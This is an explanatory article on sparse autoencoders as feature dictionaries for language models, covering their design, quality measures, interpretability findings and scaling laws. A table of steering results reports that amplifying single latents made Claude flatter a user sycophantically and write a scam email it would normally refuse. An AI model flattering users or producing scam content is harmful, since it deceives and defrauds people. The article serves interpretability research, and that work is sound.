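# Sparse autoencoders as a feature dictionary for a single model: what they recover, how they scale, and what each new model costs

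## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why is it tied to one model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as text in Arabic script, whereas a single number in the raw vector often has no clear meaning. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

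The method took its present form in 2023, in parallel work by two groups. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic decomposed a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) was already circulating as a manuscript when the Anthropic paper came out. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying mathematics to studies in the 1990s that broke natural images into sparse components and found a surprising resemblance to cell activity in the visual cortex.

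### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector. Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how every block reads from a shared running vector, the residual stream, and adds its own output back. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier blocks.

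An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes for one token at one place, called a site, such as the residual stream after layer 20. The subject model is the model being studied.

Each number in an MLP's activations is the output of one neuron. Some neurons have a clear meaning, but many do not, so the simplest method, reading the numbers one at a time, is often uninformative. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and an observer learns very little from knowing that it is active.

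### More features than dimensions

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A feature here is a concept that the subject model represents, such as "this text is in French". A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, so a model with more features than that must let some directions overlap, and each neuron then takes part in many features. The linear representation hypothesis adds a claim about form. It holds that each feature is a fixed direction, and that an activation h is roughly a weighted sum of the features present:

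h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where φ₁ is the direction of the first feature and α₁ its strength on this token.

Overlap would ruin such a scheme if most features were present most of the time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why sparsity matters with a small example of three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is present, with strength t, measuring along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2, and discarding the negative values recovers the correct strengths exactly. If all three are present at equal strength, they cancel to zero, and no method can distinguish that state from one with no features present.

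The overlaps can be much smaller in higher dimensions. Among d unit-length directions in m dimensions, the largest overlap (the size of the inner product of two directions) is at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))), a limit called the Welch bound. This minimum is 0.5 for three directions in a plane, but only about 0.015 for 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions. Real feature directions may overlap much more.

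Neither hypothesis is settled. Barez and colleagues treat linear representation as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. For many concepts, researchers can use a single direction to detect the concept and push a model's behaviour towards it. But other representations don't fit this description. Days of the week and months, for example, appear to lie on circles. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular features each have their own neuron, rotating the features by 45 degrees makes both neurons polysemantic, even though the features remain perpendicular.

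Bricken and colleagues give another reason a neuron may respond to more than one feature. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron for four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it responds to two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two features, even without superposition. An SAE assumes both hypotheses without testing them, and it returns a dictionary whether or not they hold.

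### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let x be an activation of n numbers, and let the dictionary have M entries, with M usually much larger than n. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes a strength for every entry:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

W_enc is a matrix with one row per entry, b_dec and b_enc are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The second half, the decoder, adds up the dictionary's directions in those proportions:

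x̂ = b_dec + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_M(x)d_M

The directions d₁ to d_M are the columns of a second matrix, W_dec. Each dictionary entry, with its direction and strength, is called a latent. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) use that word to distinguish what an SAE has learned from the features the subject model may represent, though many papers use "feature" for both. M is the dictionary size, or width. Bricken and colleagues worked with activations of 512 numbers and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Some latents, called dead latents, stop activating during training, so the number in use can be smaller than M.

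Training runs a very large number of activations through the SAE, 8 billion in that first study, and adjusts both matrices to reduce a loss:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the strengths multiplied by a constant λ. It substitutes for a count of the active latents, which would be a more natural penalty but changes only in jumps, leaving gradient descent no slope to follow. An SAE could halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. To prevent this, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues hold every direction at length one in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, as Bricken and colleagues did before them.

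Finding the best sparse combination of dictionary features for an activation is a hard search problem, and classical methods repeat the search for each new activation. An SAE's encoder instead approximates the answer with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues chose this design partly because it scales to billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger solver might extract features that the subject model could not access, since that model is itself built from similarly simple operations.

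The loss has no term for how understandable a latent is, so we can only find out whether latents have meanings by inspecting them after training.

### A worked example

Take a two-dimensional activation x = (3, 5) and a dictionary of four latents with these directions:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), d₄ = (−0.8, 0.6)

If the offsets are zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, each strength is the inner product of x with a direction. The four strengths are then 3, 5, 5.8 and 0.6. For example, the third is 3 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 5.8.

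If only one latent can be active, the SAE keeps the largest, latent 3 at 5.8, and sets the others to zero. The reconstruction is 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.48, 4.64). It differs from the true activation x by (−0.48, 0.36), a squared error of 0.36 compared with x's squared length of 34. Latents 1 and 2 together, at strengths 3 and 5, would reconstruct x exactly, but that requires a second active latent, and every SAE has to trade off sparsity against accuracy in this way.

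The same numbers show why an L1 penalty shrinks activations. Keep latent 3 alone, call its strength s, and set λ to 1. The loss is then

‖x − s·d₃‖² + s = 34 − 11.6s + s² + s

which is smallest at s = 5.3, not 5.8. The reconstruction falls to (3.18, 4.24) and the squared error rises to 0.61. For other values of λ the best strength is 5.8 − λ/2, so a heavier penalty means a larger underestimate. Latent 3 was the only active latent before and still is, so the lost accuracy has bought no sparsity at all.

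### Four ways to enforce sparsity

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured this shrinkage in 2024 on SAEs for real language models, using a score that equals one when reconstructions have the right size on average and falls below one when they are too small. SAEs with an L1 penalty scored below one, and their scores fell as λ increased. Rescaling the strengths after training did not fully correct the problem, because the penalty had also made the learned directions worse. Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed the Gated SAE, in which one part of the encoder selects the active latents and another sets their strengths. The penalty applies only to the first part. Other designs drop the L1 penalty.

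Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI adopted the TopK rule in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). The encoder keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero, as in the worked example with k = 1, and the main loss is the reconstruction error. Researchers can therefore choose the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it.

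With a fixed k, an SAE uses as many latents on an easy token as on a hard one. BatchTopK instead pools the values from a batch of B tokens and keeps the kB largest, so k becomes the average number of active latents per token. This makes a token's result depend on the other tokens in its batch, which should not happen once the SAE is in use. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual fix, a single threshold estimated from the values kept during training.

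JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. With the encoder weights in the worked example, an ordinary ReLU can silence latent 2 only through an offset of −5 or lower, which would also take at least 5 off its strength on every token where it should be active. A JumpReLU threshold of 5 silences it and leaves larger values unchanged. Training directly penalises the number of active latents and uses a straight-through estimator, which supplies an approximate slope where the true one is missing. McDougall and colleagues used JumpReLU for Google's Gemma 3 models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adopts it for Qwen3, a Chinese open model family, and notes that the number of active latents can adapt to the token.

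| Version | What happens to a latent's value a | Set in advance | Active latents on one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | kept if above zero | penalty weight λ | varies |
| TopK | kept if among the k largest for the token | k | k |
| BatchTopK | kept if among the kB largest in a batch of B tokens | k | varies, with average k |
| JumpReLU | kept if above the latent's learned threshold | penalty weight λ | varies |

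No version is best for every purpose. Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU has given the most accurate reconstruction at equal sparsity but needs the most tuning, and that better reconstruction does not reliably improve results on practical tasks.

### Measuring quality

Three basic measures show how well an SAE works. The first is L0, the average number of latents active per token. L0 was 1 in the worked example, and the SAEs for Gemma 3 have target values between 10 and 150.

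Explained variance measures how closely the reconstructions match the original activations. It is one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the average squared distance of activations from their mean. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean activation. If the activations in the worked example had a mean of zero and all had the same length and error as x, explained variance would be 1 − 0.36/34, or about 0.99. Real SAEs score lower. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), which studies activations of 4,096 numbers from the open model Llama-3.1-8B, uses 0.85 on unseen text as the threshold for its main experiments.

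An SAE can rebuild most of the variance and still lose something small that the subject model depends on. The third measure therefore puts the reconstruction in place of the activation, lets the subject model finish its computation, and records how much worse it predicts the next token. Researchers often convert this rise in loss into a percentage called loss recovered:

(loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

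where "with zeros" means that they have wiped out the activation entirely. Bricken and colleagues reached 79% with the dictionary they studied most closely, which means that the reconstruction cost their model 21% as much as losing the MLP altogether.

This percentage can make an SAE look better than it is, because wiping out the residual stream damages a deep model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and it scored 98.2%. Yet with that reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4. The compute comparison shows much more clearly how much the reconstruction missed, so the raw rise in loss, or an equivalent like this one, is a better basis for comparing SAEs.

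A dictionary could score perfectly on reconstruction and sparsity and still explain nothing. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could give every possible activation its own direction, so it would reconstruct everything with an L0 of 1.

### Why a dictionary belongs to one model and one site

Each direction in a dictionary is a list of coordinates, and in the residual stream those coordinates are largely set by chance during training. Every block reads from the stream and writes to it through learned matrices. Elhage and colleagues observed in 2021 that rotating the whole stream, and all those matrices to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023) on a trained model of about 200 million parameters, after a small change to its normalisation step.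 Random rotations changed its loss of about 3.02 only slightly, and by much less than changing the random seed does.

Training does favour the axes to some extent. The same experiments began from the finding that a few coordinates take extreme values, which the three researchers tentatively attribute to Adam, the standard optimisation algorithm. But this bias does not determine which feature ends up on which axis, so there is no reason to expect the same arrangement in two models that start from different random numbers.

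If a second model's activations were the first model's rotated by 90 degrees, the activation (3, 5) from the worked example would become (−5, 3) but mean the same thing. The old dictionary would then give the values −5, 3, −0.6 and 5.8, so latent 4 would be active instead of latent 3, with the same strength and the same squared error of 0.36. A researcher who had labelled latent 3 "French" and latent 4 "computer code" would mistake French text for code, and the mistake could not be detected from the error. This happens only because d₄ is d₃ turned by 90 degrees. In thousands of dimensions, a random rotation would hardly ever turn one learned direction into another, and the old dictionary would reconstruct the activations badly. Real models also differ by more than a rotation. They may have learned different features, and if their activation vectors have different numbers of entries, the old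 matrices cannot be applied to them.

The numbering of latents is also arbitrary. Swapping latents 3 and 4, along with their rows and columns in the two matrices, leaves the loss unchanged, so a latent's number reflects little more than the random start of the SAE's training. Latent 4,217 in one model's dictionary therefore gives no information about latent 4,217 in another's. Bricken and colleagues found that the numbers differed even between two one-layer transformers with the same design and training data but different random seeds. The latent for Arabic script was number 3,450 in the first dictionary and 1,334 in the second. They matched the two by comparing activations, which had a correlation of 0.91 over about 41 million tokens. Similar features can thus exist in two models, but someone has to train the second dictionary before looking for the match. How much an old dictionary can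 shorten that work has to be tested separately.

A dictionary also describes only what the model represents at the site where it was fitted. A direction written into the residual stream can persist through many layers, and Shi and colleagues note that separate dictionaries may then learn it repeatedly. But later blocks also add features that earlier ones lacked, and the output of an attention block is a different vector from the stream it feeds. The typical size of activations can also vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. McDougall and colleagues therefore trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of Gemma 3: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP.

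## What do the latents recover, and what do they miss?

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues decomposed a one-layer model far simpler than any commercial model, so it was unclear whether the method would work on a large one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, all using ReLU encoders and an L1 penalty.

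All three SAEs read the residual stream halfway through the model. The team expected to find abstract features there, and training takes less compute because the stream has fewer numbers per token than an MLP layer. A model may also spread one feature across several layers, whose outputs the stream adds together. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, or fewer than one in 100,000 in the largest dictionary. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

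### Latents for bridges, bugs and addition

Templeton and colleagues first tested whether a latent's concept is present in the text when the latent is active, a property they call specificity. They chose four latents with easily stated meanings: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated about 1,000 activations of each on a scale from 0 (the name is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the name fits the text cleanly). The strongest activations consistently got high ratings, but because the four latents were hand-picked, we can't infer from them how specific a typical latent is.

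Other latents responded to concepts that no single word marks. One was active on a misspelled variable name in Python and on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. It was also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs, so Templeton and colleagues named it "code error". Another was active on functions that add numbers, including those that did so only by calling another function.

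The Golden Gate Bridge latent also responded to the bridge in several languages. When the team gave Claude the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, this latent had the highest average activation every time. It was also active on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE had trained only on text, so Claude must represent the bridge in similar ways in text and images. Other latents generalise less well. Some that respond to Python syntax also respond to Java, but not to the more distant Haskell. In GPT-4, Gao and colleagues likewise found latents that respond to one concept in several languages, and others for technical ideas such as algebraic rings.

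### Are the latents just neurons?

An SAE would be unnecessary if its latents copied neurons in earlier layers. To check, Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of latents from the smallest dictionary with every neuron in the layers before it. For 82% of the sampled latents, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

A correlation of 0.3 means the neuron accounts for only 9% of the variation in the latent, but this is still far more than chance would produce. If the signals were independent and roughly normally distributed, the best of 200,000 neurons would reach a correlation of only about 0.015 over 100,000 tokens. So most latents are not copies of single neurons, but many are related to them, as we would expect when MLPs write to the residual stream.

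The team also had Opus describe 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, then use each description to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the latents. The team inspected 50 of each by hand and found that the neurons were typically active in several unrelated contexts.

Later work on other models is more favorable to neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The "memories" are the MLP's neurons, each paired with the vector it writes to the residual stream. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which covers Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 among other models, concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". A transcoder, a relative of the SAE, predicts a layer's output from its input. Both papers study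 MLPs, where neurons are the natural alternative, so they don't overturn the result for Claude's residual stream. They suggest that the advantage of learned features over neurons depends on the site and the method.

High interpretability scores also need a control. In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point to experiments on models with randomised weights. In several settings, SAEs trained on those models scored about as high on average as SAEs trained on real models. A high average score therefore doesn't prove that the latents describe something the subject model has learned.

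### Changing behaviour through a latent

If a latent stands for a concept that the model uses, then changing its strength should change the output in a predictable way. Templeton and colleagues tested this by steering. They fixed one latent at a chosen strength s′ on every token and let Claude continue from the altered activation:

x′ = x + (s′ − s)d

where x is the original activation, s the latent's original strength and d its direction. They expressed s′ as a multiple of the highest strength the latent had reached on the SAE's training data.

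| Latent | Multiple of maximum | Effect on Claude's output |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | described itself as the bridge |
| Code error | 3 | invented an error message for correct code |
| Code error | −5 | gave the result that faulty code would have had without the bug |
| Addition | 5 | gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2 |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | lavishly praised a user who claimed to have coined "Stop and smell the roses" |
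| Scam emails | 10 | wrote a scam email that it would normally refuse to write |

These effects are good evidence for the names, because the team chose them by looking only at the text that activates each latent. But steering usually required strengths that the latents never reach naturally. The team suspects this is because related latents are normally active together, whereas steering changes only one. At 100 times a latent's natural maximum, Claude typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

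Even a successful edit may not reveal how the model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changes the answer through a route the model doesn't otherwise use. The formula above also leaves unchanged any part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so steering can succeed even when the dictionary is very incomplete.

Removing latents avoids setting them to unnatural strengths. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and set the active latents to zero one at a time. The five with the largest effect on the answer, Sacramento, represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These are the intermediate facts a person would use, though the team admits the example is somewhat cherry-picked.

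Researchers can also build a steering direction without an SAE, by subtracting the activations on texts that lack a concept from those on texts that have it. The team tried this on seven concepts for which steering with a latent had already worked. The simpler directions worked about as well in two cases and failed in five. The comparison is biased towards the SAE, because the team chose only concepts where the SAE had succeeded and gave the simpler method only one or two examples of each kind of text. The team says the simpler method might do as well or better with more examples.

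### Strong and weak activations

Researchers usually name a latent after the texts that activate it most strongly, but weak activations are far more common. By Opus's ratings, the Golden Gate Bridge latent's median activation is on text unrelated to the bridge. A name that fits the strongest examples may therefore be wrong for most of the text that activates the latent.

Templeton and colleagues report the same pattern, that specificity falls as activations weaken. Among the weaker activations of the Golden Gate Bridge latent they found other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. They give several possible reasons:

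- Claude may use strength to express its confidence that a concept is present.
- Weak activations may mark related ideas.
- The SAE may have separated the features badly.
- Overlapping directions may interfere with each other.
- The name itself may be slightly wrong.

The first two would make weak activations informative and the next two would make them noise, but the ratings cannot tell these cases apart.

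The team is not very worried about this, since the largest activations influence behaviour most, and they say that setting the weakest to zero can improve specificity without much loss of accuracy. That makes it reasonable to use a latent's name as a guide to its strongest effects. But it would be risky to ignore latents merely because others are more active. In the Kobe Bryant example, the Lakers latent ranked 70th by activation strength and the California latent 97th, and only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten that mattered most to the answer.

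A fairer test samples weak activations in proportion to how common they are. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) sorted each latent's activations from weakest to strongest and split them into ten equal groups. They then showed an evaluator four texts from one group and a fifth on which the latent was inactive, and asked which text was the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose served as the human evaluators and were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time in the strongest groups.

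Accuracy in the weakest groups was up to 20 percentage points lower than in the strongest but still well above chance, so weak activations carry information. But they don't always carry the same information as strong ones. In a second test, every text activated the latent, and the intruder differed only in how strongly it did so. When the intruder came from the weakest group and the other texts from the strongest, the language model Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time. If each latent stood for one concept that is simply present or absent, the model should have done no better than chance.

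Paulo and Belrose used SmolLM2, which has only 135 million parameters, and TopK SAEs, which discard many weak activations. Their results may be worse for larger models. Gao and colleagues also used TopK and found that most latents in GPT-2 small made sense even on randomly chosen activations, but they judged that a large fraction of random activations in GPT-4 did not yet fit a single meaning well enough.

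### When a latent stays silent

A latent can also miss text it should respond to. Templeton and colleagues had no good way to measure how often this happens, and their Wikipedia test covered only one latent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a way to measure it for thousands of latents. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that also activate it. The method never uses a name for the latent, so a bad name cannot affect the score.

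They applied it to a dictionary of 1 million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new texts did not seem to explain these failures. Human judges reviewed 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a latent and called 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

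About 6% of the well-scored latents missed at least half of the text they seemed to describe. Tian and colleagues had already excluded latents that were rarely active or that often failed on shortened versions of their own examples, which removed 79% of the latents they had sampled and may have lowered this share. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, so a wider dictionary may cover more concepts but detect each one less reliably.

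Whether a latent is active can also depend on context. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which studies Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, describes latents that are active on a prompt but inactive when that prompt becomes part of a more specific one. These latents had slightly lower interpretability scores on average, but the difference was too weak for poor interpretability to explain much of the loss of activation.

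### Concepts with no latent of their own

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet in their largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They looked for a concept's latent by giving Claude a phrase that named the concept and taking the five most active latents on the last token. Claude then described each latent, and a person judged whether the concept, or some part of it, was central to the description.

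This search could miss a latent that ranked sixth or had a bad description, so the true share of boroughs may be somewhat higher than 60%. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examines the single latent that best predicts the answer in each of many classification tasks, and reports that some of these latents have incorrect descriptions and others seem unrelated to the task. Still, Templeton and colleagues believe they are probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, even at this one site. They estimate that finding all the features in all layers with their methods would take much more compute than training Claude.

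Whether a concept gets a latent depends heavily on how often it occurs in text. The team tested this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 single-word names from each category. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the same simple rule fitted all three. A concept had an even chance of getting its own latent if it occurred slightly less than once per N tokens, where N is the number of latents that were not dead:

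frequency needed ≈ 1/N

The number of working latents, N, was about 1 million in the smallest dictionary, 2.7 million in the middle one and 12 million in the largest. The largest should therefore include about half of the concepts that occur once in every 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion working latents for an even chance of being included.

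The team speculates that Zipf's law may explain this. In many collections, the nth most common item appears about 1/n as often as the most common one. If an SAE with N latents learned the N most common concepts, the rarest of them would have a frequency proportional to 1/N.

Rare concepts would also need more training data. If an SAE has to see a concept a fixed number of times to learn it, concepts ten times rarer would need ten times as much data. Training compute scales with the number of latents multiplied by the amount of data, so if the SAE also needs ten times as many latents, reaching those concepts would take about a hundred times as much compute.

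A rare concept may lack a latent because it appeared too rarely in the SAE's training data, or because Claude represents it only weakly. It is unclear which, since the SAEs were trained on text much like Claude's own training data. If the SAE's training data is the problem, researchers could add more text about the subjects they care about instead of making the SAE wider. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that this kind of specialised sampling improves access to rare concepts.

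A model can represent a concept that has no latent of its own in the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues point out that two latents, one for large cities that are not capitals and one for places in New York State, would together identify New York City. Searching a dictionary for a dangerous concept and finding no latent with that name is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

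An SAE can miss features because of its sparsity setting as well as its width. With artificial data, researchers know the true dictionary and can count how much of it an SAE recovers. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test with 128 true features, where a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with k set to 20 but only 23.4% with k set to 50. No one has a list of the true features of a language model, so a similar failure there would be much harder to notice.

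### What the missing part costs the model

The London boroughs test covers only concepts that somebody thought to look for. Replacing the subject model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction measures how much worse the model predicts text because of everything the SAE misses, whether or not it has a name. With Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 SAE, predictions worsened as much as they would from a 90% cut in training compute, even though the "loss recovered" score was 98.2%.

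Zeroing the residual stream inflates the score so much because it removes everything the model has computed about a token so far, including which token it is, and leaves the later layers almost nothing to work with. Zeroing one MLP's output does much less harm because the rest of the stream survives, so the 79% that Bricken and colleagues measured on an MLP cannot be compared with the 98.2% for GPT-4.

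Some invented numbers show how such a high score can go with such a large loss of compute. Suppose a model's normal loss is 2.0 and zeroing the stream raises it to 10. A score of 98.2% means that the reconstruction causes 1.8% of that increase:

0.018 × (10 − 2.0) ≈ 0.14

The loss therefore rises from 2.0 to 2.14. Even this small increase matters, because a language model's loss falls slowly as training compute grows. If ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 7%, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a loss of 2.14.

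A modest error in many common features could raise the loss as much as the complete absence of many rare ones, so the result does not mean that 90% of GPT-4's features are missing. It is also not a limit on what SAEs can do, because Gao and colleagues ran out of compute before this SAE had finished improving, and they trained it on passages of only 64 tokens, which they say may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

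## How does reconstruction improve as the dictionary grows?

Besides their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4, Gao and colleagues trained many smaller SAEs until these had nearly stopped improving, then fitted a formula to the results. The formula gives the reconstruction error (one minus explained variance) at one site five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, for a dictionary with n latents, k of which are active on each token.

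### The scaling law and its floor

The simplest formula that fits such data is a power law, L = A·n^(−α). Taking logarithms gives a straight line, ln L = ln A − α ln n, and a larger α means error falls faster as the dictionary grows. Both A and α depend on k. If ln A and α each vary linearly with ln k, the formula gains a term in ln k and another in the product of ln k and ln n.

A power law by itself would bring the error to zero in a large enough dictionary. Gao and colleagues found that the fit improved substantially when they added a floor, a second term that depends on k but not on n. With their constants for GPT-4, the law is

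L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Now set k to 32, so that ln k is about 3.47. The two terms containing ln n combine into −(0.017 + 0.042 × 3.47) ln n, or −0.163 ln n. The rest of the first exponent is −0.50 + 0.26 × 3.47 = 0.40, and exp(0.40) is 1.49. The second exponent is −1.61, which gives a floor of 0.199:

L(n, 32) ≈ 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.199

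| Latents (n) | First term, k = 32 | Total error, k = 32 | Total error, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.220 | 0.419 | 0.336 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.157 | 0.356 | 0.277 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.100 | 0.299 | 0.231 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.199 | 0.177 |

Making the dictionary 128 times larger therefore lowers the error from 0.42 to 0.30, and two-thirds of the remaining error is the floor. The part above the floor halves each time the dictionary grows about 71-fold. At that rate, an error of 0.25 would require about a billion latents, and 0.21 would require on the order of ten trillion. If the law holds, about a fifth of the variance stays unexplained with 32 active latents, however large the dictionary becomes.

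Raising k, the number of latents active on each token, reduces error faster than widening the dictionary. At 131,072 latents, raising k from 32 to 128 lowers the error to 0.336, and matching that with k still at 32 would take about 19 times as many latents. Widening the dictionary also helps more when k is larger, with the scaling exponent rising from 0.163 to 0.221. But doubling k lowers the error floor by less than 6%, and every extra active latent must also be interpreted on every token.

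k can also be too large. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 numbers, the trends change as k reaches 256 to 512. Gao and colleagues found that many latents in these SAEs were active on a large share of tokens. With so many latents allowed at once, an SAE can reconstruct activations well by learning the few hundred directions that explain the most variance, so a wide dictionary adds little.

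The 0.30 figure for 16.8 million latents is an extrapolation. The published fit covers dictionaries of roughly ten thousand to a few hundred thousand latents, and the only SAE trained at the larger size never converged, so it cannot confirm the prediction. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also reports power laws, for SAEs trained on text embeddings that each represent a whole scientific abstract as one vector. The exponents range from 0.12 to 0.18 and rise with k, though that formula has no floor term.

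### Training to convergence or to a budget

The law above describes SAEs trained to convergence, the point at which more data hardly lowers the error. A developer can instead fix the amount of compute, look for the combination of dictionary size and training length that gives the lowest error, and stop there even if the SAE is still improving. Developers often plan language models this way, and Templeton and colleagues used scaling laws to guide the training of their SAEs for Claude. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted

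L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084)

where C is the compute spent on the SAE as a fraction of the compute used to train GPT-4. Ten times the compute shrinks the second term by 18%. The floor in this formula is 0.09, while the convergence law puts it between 0.16 and 0.20 for values of k from 32 to 512. Unlimited compute would pay for an unlimited dictionary, so the two floors ought to be similar. The gap suggests that the data fix the floor's value only loosely, even though both fits are better with a floor than without one.

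Gao and colleagues consider the budget approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. The lowest loss for a given compute budget is a sensible target for a language model, which people use for its predictions. But people use an SAE for its latents, and a wider dictionary gets a lower error partly because it has more latents to choose from. Training to convergence shows the best reconstruction the method can reach at each dictionary size. In practice, Gao and colleagues would choose a training length between the lengths these two approaches give.

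However, larger dictionaries need more training tokens to converge. The number of tokens grew roughly as n^0.65 on GPT-4 and n^0.6 on GPT-2 small, where n is the number of latents. Compute scales with latents multiplied by tokens, so at the GPT-4 rate it grows as about n^1.65. Going from 131,072 to 16.8 million latents, which lowers the error from 0.42 to 0.30, would then take 23 times as many tokens and about 3,000 times as much compute. The activations for all those tokens must also be computed or stored.

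Even this may be too low for the widest dictionaries. If k stays fixed while tokens grow more slowly than latents, the average latent is active on fewer training tokens, 82% fewer after the same 128-fold increase in latents. Gao and colleagues point out that the trend must eventually break, because otherwise the training signal for each latent would shrink towards zero.

### Larger subject models need larger dictionaries

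Gao and colleagues held k at 32 and compared autoencoders across a series of OpenAI models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's architecture and training set-up. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their errors fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. The number of extra latents a larger model needs therefore increases as the target error gets lower.

Reusing a smaller model's dictionary recipe on a bigger model will probably give a worse reconstruction. Keeping k fixed at 32 may exaggerate the problem. If larger models represent more features on each token, 32 latents cover a smaller share of them, and a larger k would remove some of the difference. Consistent with this, tokens later in a passage are harder to reconstruct within a single model, and Gao and colleagues suggest that the residual stream holds more features there. They did not test whether raising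 k along with model size would close the gap, and the comparison covers only one family of models.

### Where the floor might come from

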